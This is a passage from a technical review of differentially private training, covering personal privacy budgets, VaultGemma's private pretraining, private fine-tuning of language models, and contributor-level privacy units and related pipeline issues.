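The first term is the distortion from the penalty λ on large coefficients. It shrinks as μ, a measure of how varied the weighted data are, increases. The second is the privacy noise for d coefficients, where η is proportional to λ times the sum of everyone's epsilons. The third comes from random errors in the data. It grows when a few people have most of the weight, because that increases ‖w‖, the L2 norm of the weights.

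If 100 people have an epsilon of 0.01 and 900 have an epsilon of 1, the epsilons add up to 901. Applying the strictest budget to all 1,000 people would give a total of 10, so personal budgets make the second term about 90 times smaller.

The privacy proof depends on the penalty, which gives the error function a single minimum with sides steep enough that changing one person's data can move the minimum only a short distance, in proportion to that person's weight. The penalty does not guarantee this for neural networks.

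### Tracking what each record has spent

Standard accounting assumes that every example's gradient has the maximum length at every step. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) observe that many examples are easy to learn and have much shorter gradients, so their privacy loss is smaller than the published epsilon. The paper defines an epsilon for each example based on its gradients during training, and finds that examples under the same uniform budget can have very different privacy losses.

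This individual accounting measures privacy loss after it has happened, whereas a personal budget limits it in advance. A contributor whose example turned out to be easy would get strong protection without having chosen it. The individual figures also depend on the private data, so publishing them could reveal something about that data.

A privacy filter uses individual accounting during training. In Feldman and Zrnic's version, as described by Boenisch and colleagues, a program keeps a running total of each example's privacy loss and removes the example when the total reaches the budget. Examples with small gradients can then stay in training longer. The benefit is limited because the examples that stay longest are usually those the model has already learned.

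Boenisch and colleagues added personal budgets to the filter by giving each example its own limit on epsilon. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.3% with standard DP-SGD at an epsilon of 0.3, 93.6% with the filter, and 94.2% when half the examples had a limit of 0.31 instead of 0.3. Such a small change in epsilon is unlikely to have caused the 0.6-point gain, which is close to the variation between runs. The filter had to use the whole dataset in every step, which restricts it to small datasets and models.

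### Whose data counts less?

In the CIFAR-10 example, the 34% of images with the strictest privacy budgets make up about 20% of an average batch under Sample. Under Scale, they appear as often as the others, but their smaller clip norm limits them to about 21% of the total maximum gradient length. Whether this harms contributors with strict budgets depends on how similar their data are to everyone else's.

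People with strict privacy budgets benefit from individual budgets when the budgets are unrelated to the data. Boenisch and colleagues randomly assigned MNIST examples an epsilon of 1, 2 or 3, with 54% at 1, and measured accuracy on the examples at 1. Accuracy was 97.4% with the Sample method, 96.6% when every example had an epsilon of 1, and 95.4% when the model was trained only on the examples at 1. People with strict budgets each contributed less, but they gained from what the model learned from similar data with looser budgets.

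By contrast, the model became much less accurate on one kind of example when all the examples of that kind had a strict budget. In another test, Boenisch and colleagues gave one CIFAR-10 class an epsilon of 1 and the other nine an epsilon of 2, and repeated this for each class in turn. On average, accuracy on the strict class was 26%, compared with 55% when every class had an epsilon of 2. For the hardest class, it fell from 33% to 7%. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose by about two points.

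That comparison overstates the harm from personal budgets, because giving everyone an epsilon of 2 would break the privacy promise made to the strict class. Without personal budgets, the trainer would have to either use an epsilon of 1 for everyone, which the test did not include, or drop the strict class from training, which would leave the model unable to learn to recognise it.

If a group chooses looser privacy budgets, a model can become more accurate for that group and less accurate for others, even if the data stay the same. Mühl and colleagues trained models to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, as about a quarter of people did. With an epsilon of 0.69 for everyone, the model was right for 98% of lower earners but only 25% of higher earners. When all the higher earners had an epsilon of 2.77, it was right for 74% of lower earners and 84% of higher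 earners.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *INO-SGD*, explain why this happens even in a balanced dataset. Suppose a strict group 1 and a lenient group 2 have different kinds of data. Their gradients may point in partly opposite directions, with an angle φ between them. With a small enough learning rate, the expected error for both groups falls in a given step if

1 + cos φ · (q₂n₂C₂)/(q₁n₁C₁) > ς,

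where q is a group's sampling rate, n its number of examples, C its clip norm, and ς a positive number that depends on the task. If this condition fails, the model may get worse for the strict group while it improves for the lenient one.

For example, suppose two groups of equal size have the highest and lowest sampling rates in the CIFAR-10 table, and the angle is 120 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.5. The left side is then about 1 − 0.5 × 2.6, or −0.3, so the condition fails. With equal rates, the left side would be 0.5.

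In ordinary training, this problem often fades. Once the model has learned the larger group's data, that group's gradients shrink and the other group has more influence. In private training, the budgets may run out before this happens. In Tian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, they ran out before the strict groups had recovered from their early setback.

### Can the trainer correct the imbalance?

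The usual remedies for an imbalanced dataset do not work well here. Giving more weight to the gradients of contributors with strict privacy budgets would break those budgets. Using less data from more lenient contributors wastes the privacy budgets they allowed. When Tian and colleagues randomly removed half of the more lenient contributors' data in one test, overall accuracy fell from 46.4% to 40.7%.

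The INO-SGD method reduces the weight of examples that the model already handles well, whoever they belong to. In each step, it lines up the examples in the batch from highest error to lowest and gives each one a stretch of the line as long as its clip norm. The weight is 1 along the line until a tail of fixed length at the low-error end, where it falls gradually towards 0. INO-SGD multiplies each clipped gradient by the average weight over its stretch, then sums the gradients and adds noise as usual.

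The gradual tail preserves the privacy guarantee. If the program kept only the eight examples with the highest errors, one new example could push another out, changing the sum by as much as both their clip norms combined. Discarding a fixed number of low-error examples also fails with personal budgets, because a new strict example might be discarded in place of a lenient one, whose longer gradient would then enter the sum. With the gradual tail, a new example moves the ones before it slightly further from the low-error end, which raises some of their weights. Tian and colleagues prove that these increases and the new example's own gradient together change the sum by at most the new example's clip norm.

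In one experiment, a contributor of fish photographs had an epsilon of 1 and a contributor of vehicle photographs had an epsilon of 5. INO-SGD raised overall accuracy from 46.4% to 48.7%. In another, ten contributors each held one CIFAR-10 class, with budgets from 6 to 15, and INO-SGD raised accuracy from 63.4% to 66.7%. Accuracy on classes from contributors with stricter budgets rose by about ten points. The method took almost no extra time.

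The improvement can come with lower accuracy on lenient contributors' data. In tests with ten and with a hundred contributors, the model correctly recognised more examples from the strict contributors' classes but moderately fewer from the lenient contributors' classes. Each contributor in these tests held an entire class, which makes the imbalance especially severe. A hospital where strict and lenient patients have similar illnesses would need a correction less.

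The sorting criterion also matters. When Tian and colleagues ranked all strict contributors ahead of all lenient ones, regardless of the errors, the most lenient contributor's examples were always in the tail, and accuracy on them never rose above 0.2%.

### Language models and adapters

The largest language model in these experiments is BERT, which has about 110 million parameters and is tiny by 2026 standards. Tian and colleagues' language test used a small network that classifies surnames. The methods do not depend on model size, since they only change sampling rates, clip norms or the weights of gradients.

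Many trainers now adapt a large language model by freezing its parameters and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter. DP-SGD can train adapters too, but recent work on this still gives everyone in a training run the same budget. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026), for example, tests a common kind of adapter on RoBERTa-base in separate runs at epsilons of 1, 2 and 3.

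Its settings allow a rough estimate of how much personal budgets could reduce the noise. On one question-answering task, the noise multipliers were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.23 for epsilons of 1, 2 and 3. If 34%, 43% and 23% of contributors had those budgets, respectively, and the rest of the procedure stayed the same, Scale's formula would give a shared noise multiplier of about 0.36. That is 46% less noise than an epsilon of 1 for everyone would require, a slightly larger reduction than on CIFAR-10. The effect on accuracy could still be small, as it was for BERT, because it depends on how much the noise was lowering accuracy before.

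## What does differential privacy cost a large language model?

Personal budgets help by removing some of the noise that a strict uniform epsilon requires, so they can recover at most the performance lost to that noise. The loss is large for a language model trained privately from the start. The leading example performs about as well as ordinary models from around 2020, although training it took enough computing for a far larger model. Adapting a public model to private data with differential privacy reduces accuracy much less, but it protects only the data used for the adaptation.

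### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. Google trained it with DP-SGD on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as an earlier model, Gemma 2. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the guarantee does not cover everything from one contributor.

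Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with a noise multiplier of 0.614. The average batch held about 518,000 sequences. The chips could not process that many at once, so each chip processed four sequences at a time and did this 64 times before each model update. Google also chose short sequences to make larger batches practical. In total, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of the dataset.

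### Why are the batches so large?

The noise on each coordinate of a batch's average gradient, measured in clip norms, equals the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the noise-batch ratio. For VaultGemma, it is 0.614/518,000, or about 0.0000012.

The noise on each parameter is tiny, but the model has a billion parameters. The total length of the noise is √1,000,000,000 times the noise on each parameter, or about 0.04 clip norms. With the same noise multiplier and a batch of 1,024 sequences, it would be about 19 clip norms. The average gradient is never longer than one clip norm and is usually much shorter, because the gradients of different examples partly cancel.

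A smaller batch also lowers the sampling rate, which should allow a smaller noise multiplier. Under the bound used for Sample and Scale, which holds only when the noise multiplier is fairly large, the two effects would cancel and batch size would make no difference. When the multiplier is well below 1, the noise barely hides a sequence in the batches that include it, and sampling the sequence less often cannot make up for this. The trainer therefore cannot let the multiplier fall much further, and the main way to reduce the noise-batch ratio is to use more examples.

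McKenna and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that larger batches stop helping much at around N√(ε/T) examples, where N is the number of examples in the dataset and T is the number of training steps. For VaultGemma's dataset of about 13 billion sequences, that point is above 50 million. Google's batches were about one-hundredth that size, so larger batches would have reduced the noise further.

Larger models are also harder to train privately. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, explain that the useful part of a layer's gradient lies mostly in a few directions, while privacy noise spreads evenly across all directions. If the trainer adjusts the learning rate to keep updates stable, the useful part of each update shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the layer's width, so making a layer four times as wide halves the useful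 part. Training can still work, because the noise partly cancels over many steps while the useful changes add up.

This also complicates tuning. Developers often find a good learning rate on a small model and apply it to a large one, but Wang and colleagues show that the usual rules for this fail with privacy noise. Their own rules keep the ratio of noise to signal the same in both models, and they worked in tests on models up to GPT-2.

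### Scaling laws for private training

Developers use scaling laws to plan an expensive training run from the results of many cheaper ones. McKenna and colleagues derived such laws for private training by teaching versions of BERT, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, to predict hidden words. They trained each size at 18 noise levels and once without noise, and recorded how the error depended on the model's size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio. These measurements can then be used to plan a run:

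1. The trainer specifies the available computing, the epsilon and the number of contributors, each of whom supplies one text sequence.
2. A program lists combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that use exactly that much computing. It estimates the computing as 6 × parameters × tokens processed.
3. A privacy accountant finds the noise-batch ratio that each combination needs to meet the epsilon.
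4. The program looks up the predicted error for each combination and picks the lowest.

For the same amount of computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best non-private one and trains on far more text for its size. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Non-private training works best with about 20 tokens per parameter, while private training with an epsilon from 1 to 10 usually works best with between 1,000 and 100,000. VaultGemma used about 53,000.

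Extra computing also eventually brings little improvement. With 100 million contributors and an epsilon of 1, McKenna and colleagues predict that this happens beyond about 10²⁰ operations, which is enough to train a model of 114 million parameters. To train a billion-parameter model optimally, they suggest collecting data from a billion people and using an epsilon of about 10 and about 10²³ operations.

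VaultGemma took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, by their formula. The same amount of computation could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter. Comparing VaultGemma only with other small models therefore leaves out much of what was given up for privacy.

The original laws come from experiments on smaller models than VaultGemma, trained on a different task. Google ran new experiments for VaultGemma, with a more careful search for the best learning rate, and the model's final error was within 1% of the prediction.

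These results also imply a limit on what personal budgets can achieve. With a fixed amount of computing, raising epsilon reduces the noise less and less, and eventually hardly at all. Contributors who accept looser budgets may therefore help very little unless the trainer also has enough computing power for larger batches. McKenna and colleagues found that even at an epsilon of 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like it does at an epsilon of 1 than without privacy.

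### What does VaultGemma do worse?

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of about the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019.

| Test | Score from guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations (SIQA) | 33% | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 25% | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
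| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 25% | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | About 0% | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

With the score from guessing subtracted, VaultGemma achieves about 80% of Gemma 3's result on social situations, 58% on school science, 39% on HellaSwag and 28% on trivia. Google describes VaultGemma's overall quality as similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. That is fair on average, but compared with GPT-2, VaultGemma scores nearly nine points lower on HellaSwag and almost twice as high on trivia.

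Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3. VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 learned by imitating a larger model during its initial training. Google's comparison does not include a non-private model trained like VaultGemma, so it does not isolate how much of the gap is due to privacy.

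Recall of facts suffers most because a fact may appear in only a few training sequences, whereas grammar and common patterns of reasoning appear in millions. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in their blog post announcing VaultGemma that the model essentially cannot recall a fact found in only one training sequence, but can usually provide a fact found in many.

The definition of differential privacy shows why. Suppose a model that never saw a fact would have a 0.1% chance of giving the right answer. At an epsilon of 2, one sequence containing the fact can multiply that chance by at most e² (about 7.4), to 0.74%. Two sequences raise the limit to about 5.5%, and three raise it to about 40%. No training method could make a model reliably recall a fact from one sequence at this epsilon. Better methods could help with facts that appear in several sequences, since the formal limit on those is much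 looser and noise is the main obstacle.

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) uses it as the privately pretrained model in its experiments. In their June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues presented VaultGemma as proof that private training works at production scale, but the talk was mainly about fine-tuning other Gemma models on companies' private data.

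### How accurate is private fine-tuning?

In private fine-tuning, a developer takes a model trained on public text without privacy protection and uses DP-SGD to adapt it to sensitive data. The model has already learned the language, so it needs to learn much less from the private data. Adapters help further because only their parameters need noise.

Recent experiments mostly use epsilons between 1 and 8. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) call an epsilon of up to 8 reasonable. They fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters on text made from hospital records, so private fine-tuning already works with models several times the size of VaultGemma.

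Some of the best results use a much larger epsilon. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a code-completion model with 4 billion parameters on internal code from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. On a 100-point measure of how closely the suggestions matched the real code, the base model scored 69.3, the privately tuned model 74.8 and the non-privately tuned model 75.3. Private tuning therefore achieved about 92% of the improvement from non-private tuning, or about 70% when another AI model graded the suggestions.

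The private model used only 80,000 examples, compared with 8 million for the non-private one, because training stopped when the privacy budget ran out. This makes the result more impressive, but epsilon was about 30, which formally allows any probability to change by a factor of up to about 10 trillion.

At smaller epsilons, accuracy depends heavily on the method. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on RoBERTa-base, the 125-million-parameter model from the Laplace noise experiment described earlier. The paper's own method briefly trains the model, finds the 32 or 64 main directions in which its parameters move, and then adds noise only in those directions. In SST-2 and IMDB, the model judges whether a film review is positive. In QNLI it judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in MNLI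 how two sentences are related.

| Method, at an epsilon of 4 | SST-2 | IMDB | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 95.1% | 94.2% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Noise on all parameters | 75.9% | 78.9% | 60.0% | 33.5% |
| Better of two adapter methods | 89.1% | 88.9% | 80.6% | 75.7% |
| New method, main results | 93.2% | 93.5% | 92.1% | 86.8% |
| New method, directions found privately | 78.9% | 86.0% | 65.7% | 35.8% |

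The main results come close to non-private accuracy, but accuracy falls sharply when the search for directions must also be private. The main results therefore appear to rely on directions found in the private data without noise, which the stated epsilon would not cover. Finding the directions in a related public dataset avoids this problem. It gave 90.1% accuracy on SST-2 and 90.9% on IMDB, only one or two points above the adapters. All these experiments used batches of 32 examples, and larger batches would probably have improved the other private methods.

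Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, also reduce the number of parameters that need noise by training only some of a model's layers. They choose the layers using artificial text generated with differential privacy, so the privacy guarantee covers the choice. At an epsilon of 5, this raised a 350-million-parameter model's average accuracy on four language tasks from 65.0% to 67.3%. They still describe the gap between private and non-private fine-tuning as substantial.

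### Who does fine-tuning leave unprotected?

Private fine-tuning does not protect people whose text is in the base model's training data. The base model may already have memorised personal information, and fine-tuning does not erase it. *VaultGemma* warns that calling the fine-tuned model private can create a false sense of security, especially if anyone can download the model and search it for memorised text.

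A patient could set a personal budget of epsilon 0.1 for a hospital's fine-tuning run, but that budget would not limit what the base model had already learned from the patient's public posts about their illness. Pretraining privately, as Google did with VaultGemma, avoids this problem but produces a much weaker base model.

### Do private models make more false statements?

When a language model has failed to learn a fact, it often makes something up instead of saying that it does not know, which researchers call hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tests how private training affects hallucination.

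The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 231 science articles and 124 articles about AI that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. They then gave the model the titles and asked it to write the articles. A program split the output into claims, and a second language model checked them against the real articles.

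For the AI articles, 32.9% of the base model's claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. For the science articles, the base model scored 52.1%, ordinary fine-tuning 56.1%, and private fine-tuning about 53.5% at both epsilons. The drop from ordinary to private fine-tuning was statistically significant in every case except the AI articles at an epsilon of 16.

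The private models were therefore about as accurate as the base model, and they mainly lost the benefit of fine-tuning. They also remained about as accurate on older Wikipedia articles from GPT-J's original training data. That retained accuracy is useful, but it also fits the warning that private fine-tuning does not remove what a model memorized earlier.

Because the automatic score can be wrong, five computer science students also checked claims from 30 AI-written articles. They too found more unsupported claims from the private model, although their agreement with the score on whether the source supported a claim was fairly low. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's at an epsilon of 16. Standard measures can miss this difference. The private models were often better at predicting the text of the science articles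 word by word, even though they made more false claims when writing their own.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested models that had been private, or not, from the start. The table shows the percentage of correct claims.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B, epsilon of 2 | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
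| GPT-2, 1.5B | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

Gemma 2 2B is a useful comparison because it shares VaultGemma's mix of training data, although it has twice as many parameters. VaultGemma and GPT-2 did about equally well on the science articles, even though VaultGemma had probably seen them during training and GPT-2 predates them.

One likely cause is that noise makes a model's next-word predictions less certain. The fine-tuned private models spread their probability over more words, including wrong ones. Ramesh and colleagues reproduced this effect in a toy model that learned which words follow one another in 200 sentences. Adding noise to its word counts gave some probability to word combinations that were not in those sentences, and the share of false sentences it generated rose with the noise.

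Researchers measured how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and showed it each fact between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At an epsilon of 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts.

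These thresholds would be much lower in a large training run. VaultGemma answers 11% of trivia questions at an epsilon of 2, which would be impossible if every private model needed hundreds of repetitions at an epsilon of 30. Its very large batches reduce the noise far more than a small experiment's can. A hospital fine-tuning a model on a few thousand records is closer to the GPT-2 experiment, so its model is unlikely to learn facts that appear in only a few patients' records.

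## What would a large training pipeline need to honour each contributor's budget?

A personal budget covers everything that one contributor supplies, but large training pipelines rarely group text by contributor. They merge documents from many sources, cut them into pieces of equal length, and often keep no record of who wrote what. To honour personal budgets, a trainer would have to change the privacy unit first, and then most of these steps.

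### Why is a guarantee per sequence not enough?

VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google drew more heavily on some sources than others, so a document could appear in the training data up to seven times, though for most sources the figure was below three. *VaultGemma* notes that the guarantee treats these copies as separate units.

Under the group privacy rule, k sequences together have an epsilon of up to kε and a delta of up to δ·(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), as *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) states it. Applied to VaultGemma, the rule gives these figures:

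| Sequences from one contributor | Epsilon | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 | 14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | Above 1 |

A short document that appears seven times therefore has an epsilon of up to 14 and a delta of about 2 in 100,000. Delta is a probability, so a value of 1 or more provides no privacy guarantee. Under the rule, delta reaches at least 1 at 13 sequences, or roughly 10,000 words.

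An exact calculation for DP-SGD would give smaller figures than the rule does. But it would not help a contributor with 500 sequences, about as much text as four novels. A rough calculation from VaultGemma's published settings still puts that person's epsilon above 100.

### How does contributor-level training work?

The alternative is to limit each person's total influence during training. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, compare two ways to do this. One changes what DP-SGD samples and clips:

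1. The program selects each contributor at random with a fixed probability.
2. It takes a few examples from each selected contributor and averages their gradients.
3. It clips that average to the clip norm.
4. It adds up the clipped averages, adds noise and updates the model.

One contributor can now change the sum by at most one clip norm, however much text they supplied. Sample and Scale, which assume one example per contributor, then apply directly.

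The other way is to keep at most k examples from each contributor and run ordinary DP-SGD with more noise. Charles and colleagues proved a tight privacy bound for this method. In their tests, epsilon grew almost in proportion to k, whereas the earlier general bound grew exponentially. Each contributor's budget could determine their own k. If each example has an epsilon of 0.5, a budget of 1 allows about two examples and a budget of 8 allows about sixteen.

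Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users and on news articles from 8,759 websites. Sampling contributors and sampling examples both beat the original model at every setting tested, and sampling contributors usually worked better. With a fixed amount of computing, it was best to include more contributors in each step, up to about 512, before taking more than one example from each.

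The epsilons for the news data are not real guarantees, because the accounting assumed ten times as many websites as the dataset contained. The program also shuffled the data, while the accounting assumed independent random sampling. The comparison between methods is still informative.

### What does contributor-level protection cost?

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured the loss in model quality on GPT-2 with 125 million parameters. The table shows perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

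| Data | Privacy unit | Number of units | Epsilon of 1 | Epsilon of 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails from the company Enron | All emails from one sender | About 18,000 | 33.4 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Book summaries | All summaries of one book | About 180 | 27.3 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

For the emails, raising everyone's epsilon from 1 to 8 closes only about a third of the gap to training without noise, so personal budgets between 1 and 8 could close no more than that. For the book summaries, they could close less than a tenth of the gap, probably because 180 units are too few to outweigh the noise.

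The number of contributors also matters for pretraining. McKenna and colleagues explain that their scaling experiments best represent a fixed number of users who each have unlimited text, so their suggestion of a billion people for a billion-parameter model is best read as a count of contributors, not sequences.

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The method combines the gradients from all of the model's answers to one problem and clips the result once. At an epsilon of 8, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 85% to 90% of the improvement that non-private training gave on two mathematics tests. The guarantee covers only one problem, so a teacher who supplied five problems would have an epsilon of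 up to 40.

### Who supplied each text?

Contributor-level training requires a record of where each text came from. An email service or a hospital has one, but a trainer who collects web pages usually needs a substitute. Charles and colleagues used the website's domain name. Ramesh and colleagues counted each Wikipedia article as one unit, to represent settings where every document comes from a different person.

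A guarantee for a whole website protects each of its writers at least as strongly, but it requires far more noise than a guarantee for each writer. The website can also be too narrow a substitute for the writer, since someone who writes for five websites could have five times the stated epsilon.

Many texts also concern more than one person. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice hopes that Bob is recovering well from surgery. If the trainer attributes the email only to Alice, Bob's budget does not cover it. The paper instead attributes each text to everyone involved and keeps a selection in which no person is involved in more than k texts.

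Finding the largest such selection is computationally intractable in general, but a simple method gets close. It goes through the texts from fewest owners to most, adding each one unless that would put an owner over their limit. On a collection of scientific paper abstracts, it selected about 98.7% as many texts as the best possible selection.

Even so, a limit of two papers per author left only 370,019 abstracts, about a fifth of the collection. The selection also favours papers with few authors. A model trained on it performed worse than one trained on a random selection of the same size, and the gap was at least as large as the drop in performance from dividing epsilon by 1.4.

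*Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster method for very large datasets. In each round, the algorithm proposes as many texts for each person as their remaining limit allows, and selects a text only if it was proposed for all its owners. The method also works with a different limit for each person, as personal budgets would require. But the strictest owner's limit can then exclude a shared text. For example, if one of ten co-authors has a limit of zero, their paper is left out whatever limits the other nine chose.

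These selection methods protect the content of someone's messages but not the list of people they correspond with. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (Bobocea and Smith, 2026) describes a messaging company that trains a model to predict which users will talk to each other. An attacker could use the model's predictions to infer a person's contacts, even if every message had the same text.

Their own method protects the contacts too. At each step, it computes a sum of gradients that adding or removing one person can change by at most a fixed amount, even if that person is connected to thousands of others. Accuracy was nearly the same as with the weaker protection, but training a model with only 27,000 parameters took about 5 hours instead of 9 minutes. The method also requires every text to have exactly two owners, so it is far from ready for language models.

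### Sequences that mix contributors

To save computing, Google packed short documents into one VaultGemma sequence and split long documents across several. A mixed sequence produces a single gradient, so the trainer has to apply the lowest sampling rate or smallest clip norm of anyone in it. Suppose 34% of contributors choose the strictest setting and each sequence combines text from ten randomly chosen people. About 98% of sequences would then fall under the strictest budget, so personal budgets would make almost no difference.

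Packing can also spread one person's influence to other people's sequences. If a program joins all the documents end to end and cuts the result every 1,024 tokens, removing one document moves every later cut. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to the packed sequences, so it does not cover this effect.

The solution is to pack each contributor's text separately. Chua and colleagues tried a version of this, joining all of a sender's emails into one document and drawing a random stretch of it whenever the program selected that sender. This gave the lowest perplexity of the six selection methods they compared. Separate packing wastes space, however, since a contributor with only 100 tokens fills a tenth of a sequence.

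### Copies of the same text

A personal budget covers what a contributor supplies, not every copy of it. A newspaper article may appear on hundreds of other websites, and a person's phone number may appear in records that other people supply. To cover those copies too, the trainer would have to find them and count the original contributor as one of their owners.

DP-SGD may protect repeated data more strongly in practice than has been proved. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, email addresses and phone numbers appeared up to 50 times in the fine-tuning data. With DP-SGD at an epsilon of 5 per example, the paper's attacks recovered none of them, although the formal epsilon for 50 copies is 250.

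Removing duplicates before training can break the privacy guarantee. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, added 256 near-copies of one photograph to CIFAR-10 and ran a standard deduplication program before DP-SGD. Adding or removing the original photograph then changed the deduplicated dataset by 256 images instead of one. For stated epsilons of 1, 1.5 and 3, they used an attack to show that the true values were at least 7.5, 17 and 22.

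Comparing documents across contributors uses some of their privacy budgets, and the accounting for DP-SGD does not include that loss. A trainer can avoid this problem by processing each contributor's text separately. The trainer can safely remove duplicates within one person's text, or apply a fixed filter to each document on its own if they built the filter without the private data.

### The tokenizer

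A tokenizer divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs in a large collection of text. VaultGemma uses the same tokenizer as other Google models. This tokenizer has about 256,000 tokens and was not built with differential privacy.

A tokenizer's vocabulary can reveal whose text it was built from. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) point out that "davidjl", a string from a Reddit user's data, is a token in OpenAI's tokenizers. They also trained tokenizers on web text and tested whether an attacker could tell which collections of text were included. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their best attack scored 0.771 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

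Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain that most of the evidence comes from rare tokens. A rare string may enter the vocabulary only because one source uses it often, whereas common strings enter whatever any one source contains. They tested several defences, including a limit on how much each website could contribute, but all of these still leaked information at the vocabulary sizes of commercial models.

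The risk is greatest for people who contribute a lot of text, because their text is more likely to add a rare string to the vocabulary. The simplest solution is to build the tokenizer only from text that no personal budget covers.

### Sampling people at different rates

DP-SGD's independent sampling produces batches of varying size, but large computing systems work best with a fixed size. For VaultGemma, Google padded batches that were too small, trimmed those that were too large, and used privacy accounting designed for this procedure. Padding made up less than 2% of a batch, and drawing the samples while loading the data did not noticeably slow training.

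The same kind of loader could look up a separate sampling probability for each contributor, so Sample should be practical on large hardware. Sample would not work with ordinary shuffling, which uses every example equally often.

Ganesh and Charles (2025) explain in their blog post *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that random sampling is not feasible in federated training because devices are not always available. This is a problem for Lange and colleagues' method, in which the server has to pick devices at fixed rates.

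Another kind of private training adds noise that partly cancels out over later rounds, which avoids the need for random sampling. Ganesh and colleagues explain that if a person takes part in k well-spaced rounds, that person's effective noise multiplier is the original divided by √k. A trainer could therefore honour personal budgets by limiting how many rounds each person joins.

### What happens when there is a new model?

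Privacy losses add up across training runs, as they do across the steps of one run. Google's design for training on users' devices sets an epsilon for each run. A user whose data is used in ten runs, each with an epsilon of 1, could therefore have a total privacy loss of up to 10.

A contributor who wants a lifetime limit needs one budget that covers all the training runs. *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* takes a similar approach for statistics from continuous data, limiting how many times each person can contribute over the whole stream. For model training, the company would need a permanent record of how much of the budget each contributor has used. Otherwise, someone who left and later rejoined would get a full new budget.

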